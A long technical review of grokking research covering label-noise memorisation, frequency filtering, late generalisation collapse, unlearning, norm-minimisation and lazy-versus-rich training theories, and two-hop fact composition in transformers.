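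When Doshi and colleagues switched from squared error to cross-entropy, their networks tolerated much less label noise and needed much more regularisation. Inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay. One possible reason is that squared error is lowest when outputs reach their targets, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the labelled answer's score rises further above the others. Training with cross-entropy may therefore keep strengthening memorised answers until they interfere with the network's answers on unseen pairs.

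Networks with ReLU neurons also needed more regularisation than networks whose neurons square their summed inputs. One-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks reached full inversion only with weight decay.

Other experiments suggest that memorisation does more damage when the loss is cross-entropy. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table with 10% of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, the network fitted all its training labels and scored 0% on the test set. With a decay of 0.0001, it scored almost 100% on correct labels, wrong labels and test pairs. At 0.0005 it still generalised but dropped the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to converge. A network trained with cross-entropy can therefore memorise wrong labels and still generalise, but this one did so only with a little weight decay.

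Swaroop's ReLU networks also used cross-entropy, but their final test accuracy fell from 93% with 5% of labels wrong to 55% with 10% and 21% with 15%. The networks of Doshi and colleagues still performed well with 35% of labels wrong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function, because Swaroop trained on only 30% of the table.

The evidence is clearest against the general claim that test accuracy can rise only after memorisation has gone. It is much weaker against the claim that cleanup contributed to the jump in the original transformer's test accuracy, because that network had a different loss function and design, and was trained without wrong labels.

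### Rule and memory in the same neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much more label noise. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with cross-entropy on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At 80%, the training set contains about 1,280 correctly labelled pairs and 5,100 wrongly labelled ones. They varied the width from 17 to 4,097 neurons and usually trained for 200,000 epochs.

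Once a network was large enough to fit all its labels, making it larger did not reduce test accuracy and often improved it. Stronger weight decay raised the size at which this began. Extra capacity can help a network generalise even though it also makes wrong labels easier to memorise.

At the very start of training, accuracy rose sooner on wrong labels than on correct ones. The difference was small but appeared with several optimisers. This fits the claim that memorisation comes first, because a network already using the rule should fit the correctly labelled examples sooner.

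Liu and Lu explain the effect by how much each update improves the model's fit to each example. When every update uses the whole training set, the wrong labels partly counteract the right ones, but the update still reduces the loss on both groups. At low noise, fewer examples have wrong labels, so the improvement per example can be larger for that group. With small batches, each update contains different wrong labels, and this advantage weakens or disappears.

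Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on repeated answers. In a correct addition table, each value of a is paired with each answer exactly once, so a alone doesn't help predict the answer. With random labels, some answers occur more than once for the same a by chance, and a network can use these repeats before it has learned to combine a and b.

Liu and Lu also report the effect on handwritten digits, but their figures do not support it. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy after one epoch was 10.87% on wrong labels and 2.86% on right ones. Chance alone would produce this gap. A network that gets 2.86% of images right gives a wrong digit for the other 97.14%. One in nine of those wrong digits will match a randomly chosen wrong label, which gives 10.8% accuracy on wrong labels. The same calculation predicts 6.0% for the second epoch, close to the reported 6.47%. This objection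 does not apply to modular addition, where chance is below 1%.

**Frequency filtering.** To separate the rule from the stored answers, Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights instead of deleting whole neurons. They found the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights and kept only that frequency in all three lists of its weights. The parts they kept form one network, and the remainders form another.

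Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy. The leftover network kept most of the ability to reproduce wrong labels but contributed little to generalisation. Unlike Swaroop's rebuilding procedure, filtering keeps the wave heights the network learned, so its results are better evidence that the networks had learned the rule themselves.

It still relies on knowing that the rule consists of waves. The two filtered networks also do not add up to the original, because applying ReLU to two parts separately differs from applying it to their sum.

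In another experiment, which needed no filtering, Liu and Lu replaced ReLU in a trained network with squaring, or with a mirrored ReLU that passes only negative inputs. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The general rule works with several activation functions, but the memorised answers depend more on the one used in training.

Removing the least periodic neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done, helped these networks much less than filtering did. Choosing neurons to remove by the largest effect each could have on the output also helped much less. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the network and that many neurons carry both the rule and stored answers. The clean division into two groups of neurons may therefore be specific to simpler networks with squared totals and squared error.

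They also applied a version of the filter to a transformer trained on noisy labels, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights. Accuracy on wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, and test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. This is close to a direct test of cleanup as first described. Removing much of the memorisation improved test accuracy with no further training, so growth of the generalising circuit cannot explain the improvement. But the network had already reached 76.8% while still fitting all the wrong labels, so removing memorisation accounts for only part of its final test accuracy.

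### After cleanup

The three-stage account ends with a stable network that applies the rule. Longer or harsher training can undo this.

With a weight decay of 20, the networks of Doshi and colleagues reached 100% test accuracy and stopped fitting the wrong labels, but then training and test accuracy both fell to chance because the weights had shrunk towards zero. In a network that squares each neuron's summed input, the gradients shrink faster than the weights, so past a certain point they can no longer counteract the decay. Doshi and colleagues saw this forgetting only in networks that had grokked, and only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, but not with ReLU activations or cross-entropy loss. Forgetting is therefore a side effect of extreme decay in one kind of network, not a general fourth stage of learning.

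Prakash and Martin (2026) describe a different failure, which they call anti-grokking, in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They extended an earlier paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), which reported the effect after about 10 million steps without weight decay. Their experiments used a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113.

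In both cases, test accuracy rose and later fell, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The transformer's test accuracy averaged 97% at its peak and 68% after the collapse, and the digit network's fell to about 50%. The abstract calls this a return to chance, but chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for modular addition, so both networks retained much of what they had learned.

In anti-grokking, the training set stays the same size, unlike in the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced. Their efficiency explanation also relies on weight decay, so it does not predict a collapse without weight decay. When Prakash and Martin added a weight decay of 0.01 to the digit network, test accuracy declined only slightly and then stayed near its maximum for a long time. Weight decay may therefore help a network keep the generalising solution as well as reach it.

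Prakash and Martin's measurements on one transformer suggest that the rule survived the collapse. This network used three frequencies, which made up about 89% of the energy in its embedding when it performed best. After the collapse they made up only about 12%, as many other components had grown. Yet the logits, averaged over all pairs, still peaked at the right answer, and the waves at those frequencies were stronger than before. This looks like cleanup in reverse, in which other contributions again hide a working circuit. Prakash and Martin, however, interpret the collapse as forgetting. Computing restricted loss through the collapse would help to decide between the two interpretations, because it should stay low if the circuit still works.

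To detect the collapse without test data, they shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and look for patterns stronger than random numbers would produce. Such patterns indicate a few extremely large weights. They found none before the collapse and about five per layer in the transformer afterwards. In the digit network, some of the weights came to resemble particular digits, which suggests new memorisation. But the network with weight decay also developed a few of these patterns and lost little accuracy, so they are a warning sign but not enough to cause a collapse on their own. Martin develops WeightWatcher, the software that computes this measure.

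Another way to examine what remains after grokking is to test how easily a network can forget chosen examples. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of some training data without retraining from scratch. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) applied several of these methods to image networks taken either from an early stop in training or from after a late rise in test accuracy. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, one method lowered accuracy on the images to be forgotten from 86% to 85% in the early network, and from 100% to 79% in the late one. The late network also kept higher accuracy on the other images.

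Liang and Li attribute this to better separation inside the late network. In the early network, the gradients from images to forget and images to keep had a similarity of 0.999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In the late network the similarity was 0.426, so an update could affect one group with less damage to the other.

This is not a clean comparison of networks before and after cleanup. The early network had only 79% accuracy on the images to keep, so it had not finished memorising. A network from the plateau, with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, would make a fairer comparison. The late network scored 100% on its training images and 81% on test images, which suggests that it still relied on memorisation for many of the training images.

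Low accuracy on the forgotten images is also an unreliable goal. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a network retrained without the chosen images still classified 84% of them correctly because it could generalise to them. One unlearning method reduced the late network's accuracy on these images to 6%, but it damaged the network rather than making it forget successfully, as test accuracy also fell to 48%.

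A better test is whether an attacker can tell that the forgotten images were in the training set. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. When the networks had to forget half of the images in two classes, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on the early CIFAR-10 network and 68% on the late one. The late network forgot more thoroughly by this measure, but traces of the images remained.

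## Mathematical accounts of the stages

Several researchers have tried to explain with proofs why a network keeps changing after it has fitted its training data, and why weight decay often determines how fast it changes. Their theorems apply to simplified networks, usually trained with squared error and infinitely small steps (gradient flow). Most of the papers rely on approximations and simulations, which are weaker evidence than proofs, to connect the theorems to modular addition.

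### Norm minimisation on the zero-loss set

A network's zero-loss set is the set of all weight settings that give zero training loss. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives the example of a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Its zero-loss set is the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Starting from (−1, 1), the model reaches roughly (0, 2) in about ten steps. There it fits its training example but would answer 10 for 3 + 5. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves it along the line to about (1, 1), the point with the smallest norm, where it adds correctly.

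Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that a much larger class of models behaves this way when weight decay is very weak. In a fast first phase, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of minima of the training loss. In a slow second phase, which begins after a time of about 1 divided by the decay rate, they move along that set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

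Musat proved a closely related result for squared error. Near the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set. It pulls the weights back if they move away from the set but hardly moves them along it, so weight decay alone drives the movement along the set.

A second example with two weights shows where the delay comes from. Let the loss be (uv − 1)² and the decay rate r. Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits the data, and gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

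du/dt = −2(uv − 1)v − ru

dv/dt = −2(uv − 1)u − rv

If we multiply the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v, and subtract, the loss terms cancel:

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2r(u² − v²)

The difference u² − v² therefore shrinks as exp(−2rt). At the point u = 4, v = 0.25 on the curve, the difference is 15.9. It falls to 0.1 after about 2.5/r time units, when u and v are both close to 1 and the squared norm has dropped from 16.1 to 2.0. This takes about 250 time units with r = 0.01 and about 2,500 with r = 0.001. The loss pulls the weights back to the curve within a fraction of a time unit, whatever the value of r.

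If the model in this example predicts uvx, its prediction is the same everywhere on the curve, so the norm falls a lot without changing the test loss. Boursier and colleagues state that their result is about optimisation and does not by itself imply better generalisation. Better generalisation depends on the small-norm solutions following the rule, as they do in Musat's addition example.

Musat's proof also requires that the loss be smooth and that the weights stay bounded when there is no weight decay. The first condition excludes networks with ReLU neurons, which are not smooth. The second excludes cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit. The theorems therefore do not cover the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which uses ReLU neurons and is trained with cross-entropy.

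Simulations suggest that the two phases are common in practice. Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries. They had built the table from three patterns, but the model could use up to ten. With a decay of 0.001, the model fitted the known entries by time 1, using too many patterns. All but three of the patterns began to fade around time 100, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the original table. The researchers saw a similar delay in a ReLU network with 100 neurons that learned a curve from ten points, although their theorem does not apply to that network.

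Musat also simulated the slow phase for addition modulo 37, using the approximation that the output layer adapts instantly to any change in the embedding. At every step, Musat computed the best possible output weights and moved only the embedding, so the training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, while the embeddings of the numbers formed circles. This is good evidence that a drift towards smaller weights can build the representation needed for the rule, at least with squared error.

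The predicted delay of 1/r matches some experiments well. For the transformers that learned modular addition and multiplication together, the product of the weight decay and the number of steps to generalise is between 8,000 and 9,800 for every decay from 0.1 to 0.5. This product would be constant if the time were exactly proportional to 1/r. The relation was weaker in Kataria's larger comparison, which was not limited to runs with a long delay.

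*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) extends part of the theory to the optimisers that people use in practice, including AdamW. It proves that, if the gradients are bounded, each step satisfies

new squared norm ≤ (1 − λ) × old squared norm + ρ

where λ is the effective decay per step and ρ is a limit on the growth caused by the loss. This keeps the squared norm from growing far beyond ρ/λ, but a network that starts below that level can still move up towards it. The inequality is therefore weaker than a proof that these optimisers minimise the norm.

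Both norm-minimisation theorems describe two phases, one fast and one slow, rather than three stages. The fast phase corresponds to memorisation. Circuit formation and cleanup both fall within the slow phase, and the theorems do not define a boundary between them. Test loss may fall suddenly or gradually during the slow phase, depending on the task.

### From lazy training to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without weight decay. They start from a distinction between two ways in which a network can fit data. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the output depends on their movement almost linearly:

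output ≈ starting output + (sensitivity to each weight at the start) × (change in that weight)

The sensitivities act as a fixed set of features, which the random starting weights determine. Training changes only how the network combines them. In feature learning, also called rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves.

Multiplying the network's output by a large number makes training lazy. If the output is 100 times as large, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the same answers. Larger starting weights and wider layers have a similar effect.

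Kumar and colleagues' main task has D inputs, and the target is half the square of one weighted sum of them. Earlier theoretical work shows that the number of examples needed to learn such a function is proportional to D² for a lazy network and to D for a network that learns features. On a dataset between these sizes, a network can fit the training examples with its starting features, but it cannot generalise until it learns better ones.

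Their experiments showed the delay that this argument predicts. A two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent, with no weight decay, reached a low training loss early and a low test loss much later. Scaling up its output lengthened the delay, and scaling it down far enough removed the delay. At very large scales the network never learned good features and its final test loss was poor. Kumar and colleagues could also make the delay gradually disappear in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer by rescaling its output.

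Kumar and colleagues' results seem to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who say that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression (predicting a number instead of a class) without weight decay. The two groups probably mean different things by fitting the data. With squared error and no weight decay, gradient flow stops when the training loss reaches exactly zero, so the network cannot improve afterwards. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the training loss was low but not zero, and the remaining error was enough to drive feature learning.

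Boursier and colleagues also describe a 2023 proof by Lyu and others that connects lazy training to norm minimisation. It applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The proof considers the limit in which the starting weights become infinitely large and the weight decay shrinks to zero at a matching rate. In this limit, the network first reaches the lazy solution and much later comes close to a solution that satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the norm. The proof does not describe the path between the two. Lyu and others also found that without weight decay the transition usually comes much later and is less sharp.

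*Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialisation. If so, the plateau is avoidable and reflects the starting weights more than learning in general. This account fits the rescaling experiments but does not explain why one set of features generalises and another does not.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the memorising solutions found in earlier work are the same thing as early lazy training. But a lazy network can generalise immediately, without memorising first, if its starting features suit the task. Their account also has no equivalent of cleanup. The network fits the data with one set of features and then changes those features, so there need not be a separate memorising circuit to remove.

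### What reaches the hidden layer

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides the training of a two-layer network with squared error into three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning.

In lazy learning, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features. The hidden layer learns from the error that remains, and weight decay prevents this error from disappearing. For example, if a single output weight v should equal 1 and training minimises ½(v − 1)² + ½ηv², where η is the weight decay, the minimum is at v = 1/(1 + η), which leaves an error of about η when η is small. Tian proved that in a wide network with random hidden weights, the signal that reaches the hidden layer after the output layer has fitted the answers is also proportional to η for small η, and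 contains useful information about the labels.

In Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71, a network with 2,048 hidden neurons grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem describes the signal only while the hidden features are still random, so it does not cover the later training in which the network learns the rule.

In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns independently. Tian proved that a neuron following the simplified signal climbs an energy function, which measures how closely its outputs line up with the labels across the training set:

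E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the inputs, Y the labels (with their averages removed), w the neuron's weights and σ its activation function. If the neurons square their input and are trained on the complete addition table for an odd modulus M, every local maximum of this function is a wave of a single frequency. These are the waves the rotation method uses.

A network normally trains on only part of the table, which can change the peaks of the energy function. Tian proved that the single-frequency peaks survive, with high probability, if the number of randomly chosen training examples is at least some constant times

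M × log M

The constant is unknown, so this predicts only a trend, and not the number of examples needed. From M = 71 to M = 127, M log M roughly doubles while the size of the table more than triples, so a network should need a smaller share of the table as the modulus grows. Tian's experiments, averaged over 20 random starts, followed the predicted curve closely.

Varma and colleagues explained the boundary differently, defining the critical dataset size as the point at which memorising and generalising need the same norm. In Tian's account, it is the size below which a neuron may have no generalising solution to climb towards. Tian's theorem guarantees that the peaks remain with enough data, but does not prove that they disappear with less. Tian did prove that memorisation is the only kind of peak in an extreme case, where all the training examples have the same answer.

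Between these extremes, both kinds of peak can exist, and the learning rate can determine which one training reaches. Networks trained on 20% of the table for M = 127 found the generalising solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a memorising solution with higher energy at 0.005.

In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect one another. Neurons with similar outputs push each other apart, and once the network has learned some frequencies, the signal reaching the hidden layer favours those it has not yet learned. Tian proved versions of both effects. They could explain why one of Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned a further set of matrices long after it had formed its first working circuit, although that network was trained with cross-entropy loss, which Tian's proofs do not use.

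Tian's three stages only partly match the three in the original account. Lazy learning corresponds to memorisation, but the other two stages both describe how features form, and none is devoted to removing memorised answers.

Tian argues that lazy learning must come first because it produces the signal that features need. Other results in the same paper make this less certain. If the output weights start very small, a useful signal reaches the hidden layer within the first few steps, before the output layer has fitted the data. Starting the output weights at exactly zero made networks learn features faster, by up to ten times in some deeper networks. Tian also accepts that features can form so early that no gap opens between training and test performance. So the output layer has to learn something first, but it need not memorise the whole training set.

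### How frequencies compete within a neuron

Tian's theorem identifies which features are possible, but not which one a given neuron will learn. A proof by He et al. shows how the frequencies compete in a two-layer network with small starting weights and neurons that square their input. The network is trained with cross-entropy loss on the whole addition table, without weight decay.

Each neuron's weights start as a random mixture of waves. For one frequency, let a be the size of its wave in the input weights and b its size in the output weights. The network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so the output phase should be twice the input phase. Let m be the angle by which it misses. Early in training, with a modulus of p,

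da/dt ≈ 2p × a × b × cos m

db/dt ≈ p × a² × cos m

If m is small, both waves grow, and the larger they are, the faster they grow. Growth also makes the phases align faster. Frequencies do not interfere with each other at this point, so they compete only by how fast they grow. He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the winner.

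The equations are approximations that hold while the weights are small and the network still gives nearly equal probabilities to all answers. Since the training set is the whole table, there are no unseen examples to generalise to and there is no reason to memorise. The theorem therefore explains how the waves form but does not prove that they form after memorisation.

The three stages in the paper come from a separate experiment, which trained a network of ReLU neurons on 75% of the addition table modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2. Memorisation ended at around step 2,200. Test accuracy was about 70% by then, but only because the network treats 8 + 5 and 5 + 8 identically and most test pairs were in the training data in the other order. The network failed completely on pairs that were absent from the training data in both orders.

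The network then generalised in two stages. In the first, which lasted until about step 10,000, the strongest frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss dropped sharply. In the second, the parameter norm fell and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

These three stages divide the run differently from those of Nanda and colleagues. Single-frequency waves had begun to appear by the end of memorisation, mixed with other frequencies that made the network overfit. Circuit formation therefore starts during memorisation, as it seemed to in Swaroop's networks, and both later stages include some cleanup. Weight decay here removes the unwanted part of an otherwise useful set of waves, rather than a separate table of stored answers.

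### Whether the norm has to fall

In He and colleagues' experiment, the parameter norm was still growing when test loss first fell. In the original study, the sum of squared weights declined throughout circuit formation and fell sharply during cleanup. These results are hard to reconcile if a falling norm causes generalisation.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much weight decay had accumulated. He and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.0001, so a decay of 2 shrinks each weight by 0.02% per step. By step 10,000, decay alone would have reduced a weight to about 14% of its starting value. Nanda and colleagues' settings shrink each weight by 0.1% per step, which would leave less than 0.01% after 9,400 steps. In He and colleagues' network, the effect of the loss on the weights could still have outweighed the decay when generalisation began, especially since the weights had started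 small and had to grow to fit the data.

The amount of training data may also affect the delay. Nanda and colleagues found no delay when they trained on 60% or more of their table, and He and colleagues used 75%. With so much data, the loss itself strongly favours the rule, so the network may learn it before weight decay has shrunk the weights.

The two studies also measured different quantities. He and colleagues averaged the norms of the neurons' weight vectors, while Nanda and colleagues summed the squares of all weights. The average can rise while the sum of squares falls. For example, if two neurons' norms change from 3 and 1 to 2.2 each, the average rises from 2 to 2.2, but the sum of squares falls from 10 to about 9.7. Nobody has shown that this happened in either network, but it would be worth checking, because the neurons in He and colleagues' fully trained models ended up with similar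 sizes.

The conflict does not refute the norm-minimisation theorems, because both experiments used cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero, so there is no zero-loss set to drift along. It is evidence against the broader claim that the total norm must fall before a network can generalise, as are the rising norms in Prieto and colleagues' networks. The norm also rose with squared error in Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network, which grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay.

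*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear, which seems right. In both He and colleagues' network and the original transformer, the weights became concentrated on the frequencies that the rule uses. This can happen whether the total norm rises, falls or stays constant, so how the norm is distributed across frequencies is probably more informative than its size.

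### Why the generalising circuit forms slowly

Varma and colleagues assumed in their simulation that the network learns the rule more slowly than the individual answers, so the simulation does not explain why the rule takes longer.

Nanda and colleagues conjectured that the parts of the generalising circuit are useful only together. Waves in the embedding do not reduce the loss unless later layers multiply them and the output weights convert the result into an answer. Strengthening any one part therefore does little to reduce the loss while the others are small.

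He and colleagues' equations show how slow this can be. Suppose the phases are aligned and a = √2 × b, a ratio that the equations preserve. Then, starting from b₀,

b(t) = b₀ / (1 − t/T), where T = 1/(2p × b₀)

The wave takes half of the time T to double in size. It reaches ten times its starting size by 90% of T and a hundred times by 99%. Halving the starting size doubles T. The approximation fails before T, when the weights are no longer small, but it shows how growth that follows a smooth equation can look like a long wait followed by a jump.

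This does not explain why memorising is faster, because a memorising circuit also uses several layers. Lazy training may explain the difference. With enough random features, the output layer can fit the training answers almost by itself, so the network can memorise without its layers developing together. To learn the rule, the hidden layer must change too.

Musat's simulation partly separates these effects. It always used the best output layer for the current embedding, yet generalisation was still delayed, so poor coordination between the two layers cannot fully explain the delay. In the simulation, the delay comes from the time the embedding takes to reorganise, although different parts of the embedding may also depend on one another.

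Tian argues that a network that has fitted its data has little error left to learn from, and that weight decay helps by preserving some error. Tian explains Prieto and colleagues' results with StableMax in a similar way. With StableMax, the network fits the labels more slowly, so the hidden layer receives a useful signal for longer.

These explanations suggest different remedies for the delay: larger or better-aligned starting waves, a smaller output scale, stronger weight decay, or a loss that takes longer to vanish. Each of the last three has shortened or removed the delay in at least one experiment. The causes can act together, and the one that limits the speed probably varies between networks. To compare them, an experiment could apply all four remedies to the same network and measure how much each shortens the delay.

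### Accounts without circuits or memorisation

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose that a network can generalise late without ever memorising anything. They studied networks with three layers of weights and no activation function, which compute a linear function. With weight decay, such a network can have several stable states, in which it uses both features in the data, only the stronger one, or neither. A state is metastable if a better one exists but the network would have to pass through a region of higher loss to reach it.

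Random variation between small batches of training data can push the network over this barrier. The theory, borrowed from the physics of chemical reactions, gives an average escape time of

log(escape time) = constant + barrier × (batch size / learning rate)

up to the choice of units for the barrier. Small changes in the learning rate can therefore change the delay enormously. In simulations with a batch size of 64 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, a straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in the logarithm of the escape time. They fitted the height of the barrier to these simulations and did not vary the batch size, so the result supports only half of the formula.

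Ersoy and Wiesner had to trap the networks by starting them from weights trained with stronger weight decay. A network that started in the state with one feature took about 5,500 epochs to escape, and one that started with none took over 10,000 in total. From ordinary random weights, the same network converged in about ten epochs. The experiments show that traps can cause long delays, but they don't show that ordinary training leads into them.

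In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner used only 25 training examples. Training error was lower than test error for about 1,500 epochs, and then both fell abruptly. In grokking, a network fits the training examples before test error falls. This network had not, because it was linear and the data were noisy, so it could not memorise them. Although the curves resemble those of grokking, they show delayed learning of a feature that also reduces training error.

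The mechanism is also a poor fit for Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Every update in that experiment used the whole training set, so there was no variation between batches to push the network over a barrier. The steady change in its progress measures is evidence against a trap, as it was against a random search. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that "grokking" may cover several distinct phenomena.

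Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, also leave out circuits, but they keep memorisation. They picture the space of possible weights as a set of nested regions. Random starting weights lie on a thin outer shell, memorising solutions on a shell inside it, and generalising solutions in a core at the centre. Training with the Adam optimiser and weight decay moves inwards. To leading order, they find that the number of steps between memorising and generalising is

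s / (learning rate × decay) × log(memorising norm / generalising norm)

where s depends on the task and the size of the gradients. The logarithm appears because decay removes a constant fraction of the norm per step. If the generalising norm is a quarter of the memorising norm, the journey takes twice as long as if it is half.

Luo and colleagues present this as a theorem, but the derivation includes approximations taken from observed training runs. They treat the random variation in the gradients as small and equal in all directions late in training, and set two leftover terms to zero because they were negligible in their experiments. The result also requires a small learning rate and large batches. They tested it on permutations of five objects and addition modulo 127, with ten runs per setting, and the delays followed the predicted trends. The curves include constants that depend on the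 task, so the experiments test their shape more than their absolute values.

The theory gives a simple reason for the 1/r delay, but it assumes the position of the generalising core without explaining why solutions closer to the centre should compute the rule. It also cannot describe the networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm rose, because those networks were moving away from the centre.

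## Tests on stored facts and language models

A network that has learned modular addition no longer needs to store any sums, because the rule gives every answer. Most of what a language model learns cannot be worked out from a rule like this. No rule gives the year a particular person was born, for example, so a model that answers questions about people has to store facts however well it generalises. Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup may therefore not follow one another in the same way when some of the memorised material is worth keeping.

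### A circuit for two-hop questions

A two-hop question combines two facts. For example, "When was Barack's wife born?" combines the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity. A network could store the answer to every such question separately, or it could look up the first fact and use the result to look up the second.

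Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 random relations to others, giving 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact individually, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of them (38,000). The researchers trained on some of the questions built from these 38,000 facts and kept the rest for testing.

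With 7.2 two-hop training questions per fact, the network fitted its training set by about step 14,000. Until then, its accuracy on unseen questions about the ordinary facts was at most 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On questions about the held-out facts, the network still failed completely after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues examined the network with the logit lens and causal tracing. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to see which entity that layer already points to. Causal tracing replaces one internal state with the state from a slightly different question and records how often the final answer changes. In the finished network, the layers up to the fifth look up the first fact, hold the bridge entity and carry the second relation forward. The layers above look up the second fact.

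The first half of this circuit was already in place when the network finished fitting its training set, since the logit lens showed the bridge entity in the fifth layer from then on. The bridge entity's influence on the answer was very weak at first and then increased smoothly, which is good evidence that the circuit forms gradually. The evidence for the other stages is weaker. Wang and colleagues inferred the memorising circuit from the weakness of the second hop, and did not ablate it. The circuit also strengthened over the same long period in which test accuracy rose, so these measurements do not show that a finished circuit existed while the network was still giving memorised answers.

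The delay shrank as the number of two-hop questions per fact increased. With 18 per fact, the network answered 96.7% of unseen questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training set. Changing the number of entities while keeping this ratio fixed made little difference to the delay in epochs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as correcting the idea of a critical dataset size.

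The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because fixing the ratio here also fixes the share of possible questions covered. With 20 relations per entity, there are about 722,000 possible two-hop questions about the ordinary facts. A ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of them, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. The share covered also strongly affected the delay in modular addition.

The resources the two circuits need also grow differently than in arithmetic. At a ratio of 7.2, the memorising circuit stores 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers, while the two-step circuit stores at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so neither circuit gains an advantage. In modular addition, only the resources needed for memorising grow, which is why there can be a fixed critical size.

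The need for two copies also explains why the network failed to combine held-out facts. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, and the upper layers store only facts that appeared as a second hop in training. When the researchers made the first four and last four layers share their weights, the network learned to combine held-out facts, though more slowly. A standard transformer was enough for questions that compare two entities, such as which is older, because it looks up both facts in the lower layers at the same time and needs only one copy of each.

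### Three stages on facts held out of composition

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a different group from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition, used a transformer with shared weights. Their invented world had the same size: 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, with 5% of the facts held out of composition. The test questions combined two held-out facts. The researchers used the logit lens to check whether the middle layers contained the right bridge entity, and they report three stages:

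1. Training accuracy saturates near step 100,000.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, the network begins to recover the bridge entity consistently for test questions.
3. The network learns to use the bridge entity to reach the answer, and its accuracy stabilises after 1 million steps.

The second stage most closely resembles circuit formation as Nanda and colleagues described it, because part of the computation works internally before the network can answer the questions. The third stage is also mostly circuit formation, since the second hop is still developing. Nothing here corresponds to cleanup, because He and colleagues did not measure whether stored answers were interfering.

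The first stage also involves more than memorisation. The training set had 18 two-hop questions per fact, the ratio at which Wang and colleagues' network generalised to ordinary facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Likewise, He and colleagues conclude that the network learns to combine ordinary facts early, and that the long delay is the time needed to bring the held-out facts into an existing circuit.

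He and colleagues added training questions that paired each held-out fact in the test with an ordinary one, placing the held-out fact first in some questions and second in others. No training question combined two held-out facts. Within 300,000 steps, whenever the network answered a test question correctly, the right bridge entity was present in its middle layers. The network had apparently formed the same circuit without the long delay, so the plateau is not necessary for forming it. This agrees with the modular addition experiments in which more data removed the delay. The logit lens shows only that the bridge entity is present, not that every later step is the same. However, the two kinds of network also performed equally well when they had to learn new facts.

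**A delayed jump without the circuit.** When the added questions used held-out facts only in the second position, test accuracy again rose late, but correct answers did not depend on a recovered bridge entity. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. The logit lens could miss a bridge entity represented in an unusual form, but these networks also failed to combine new facts with old ones. As in the experiment on handwritten digits, the late jump was not a reliable sign of the expected circuit. The researchers tried too few training sets to say when this happens.

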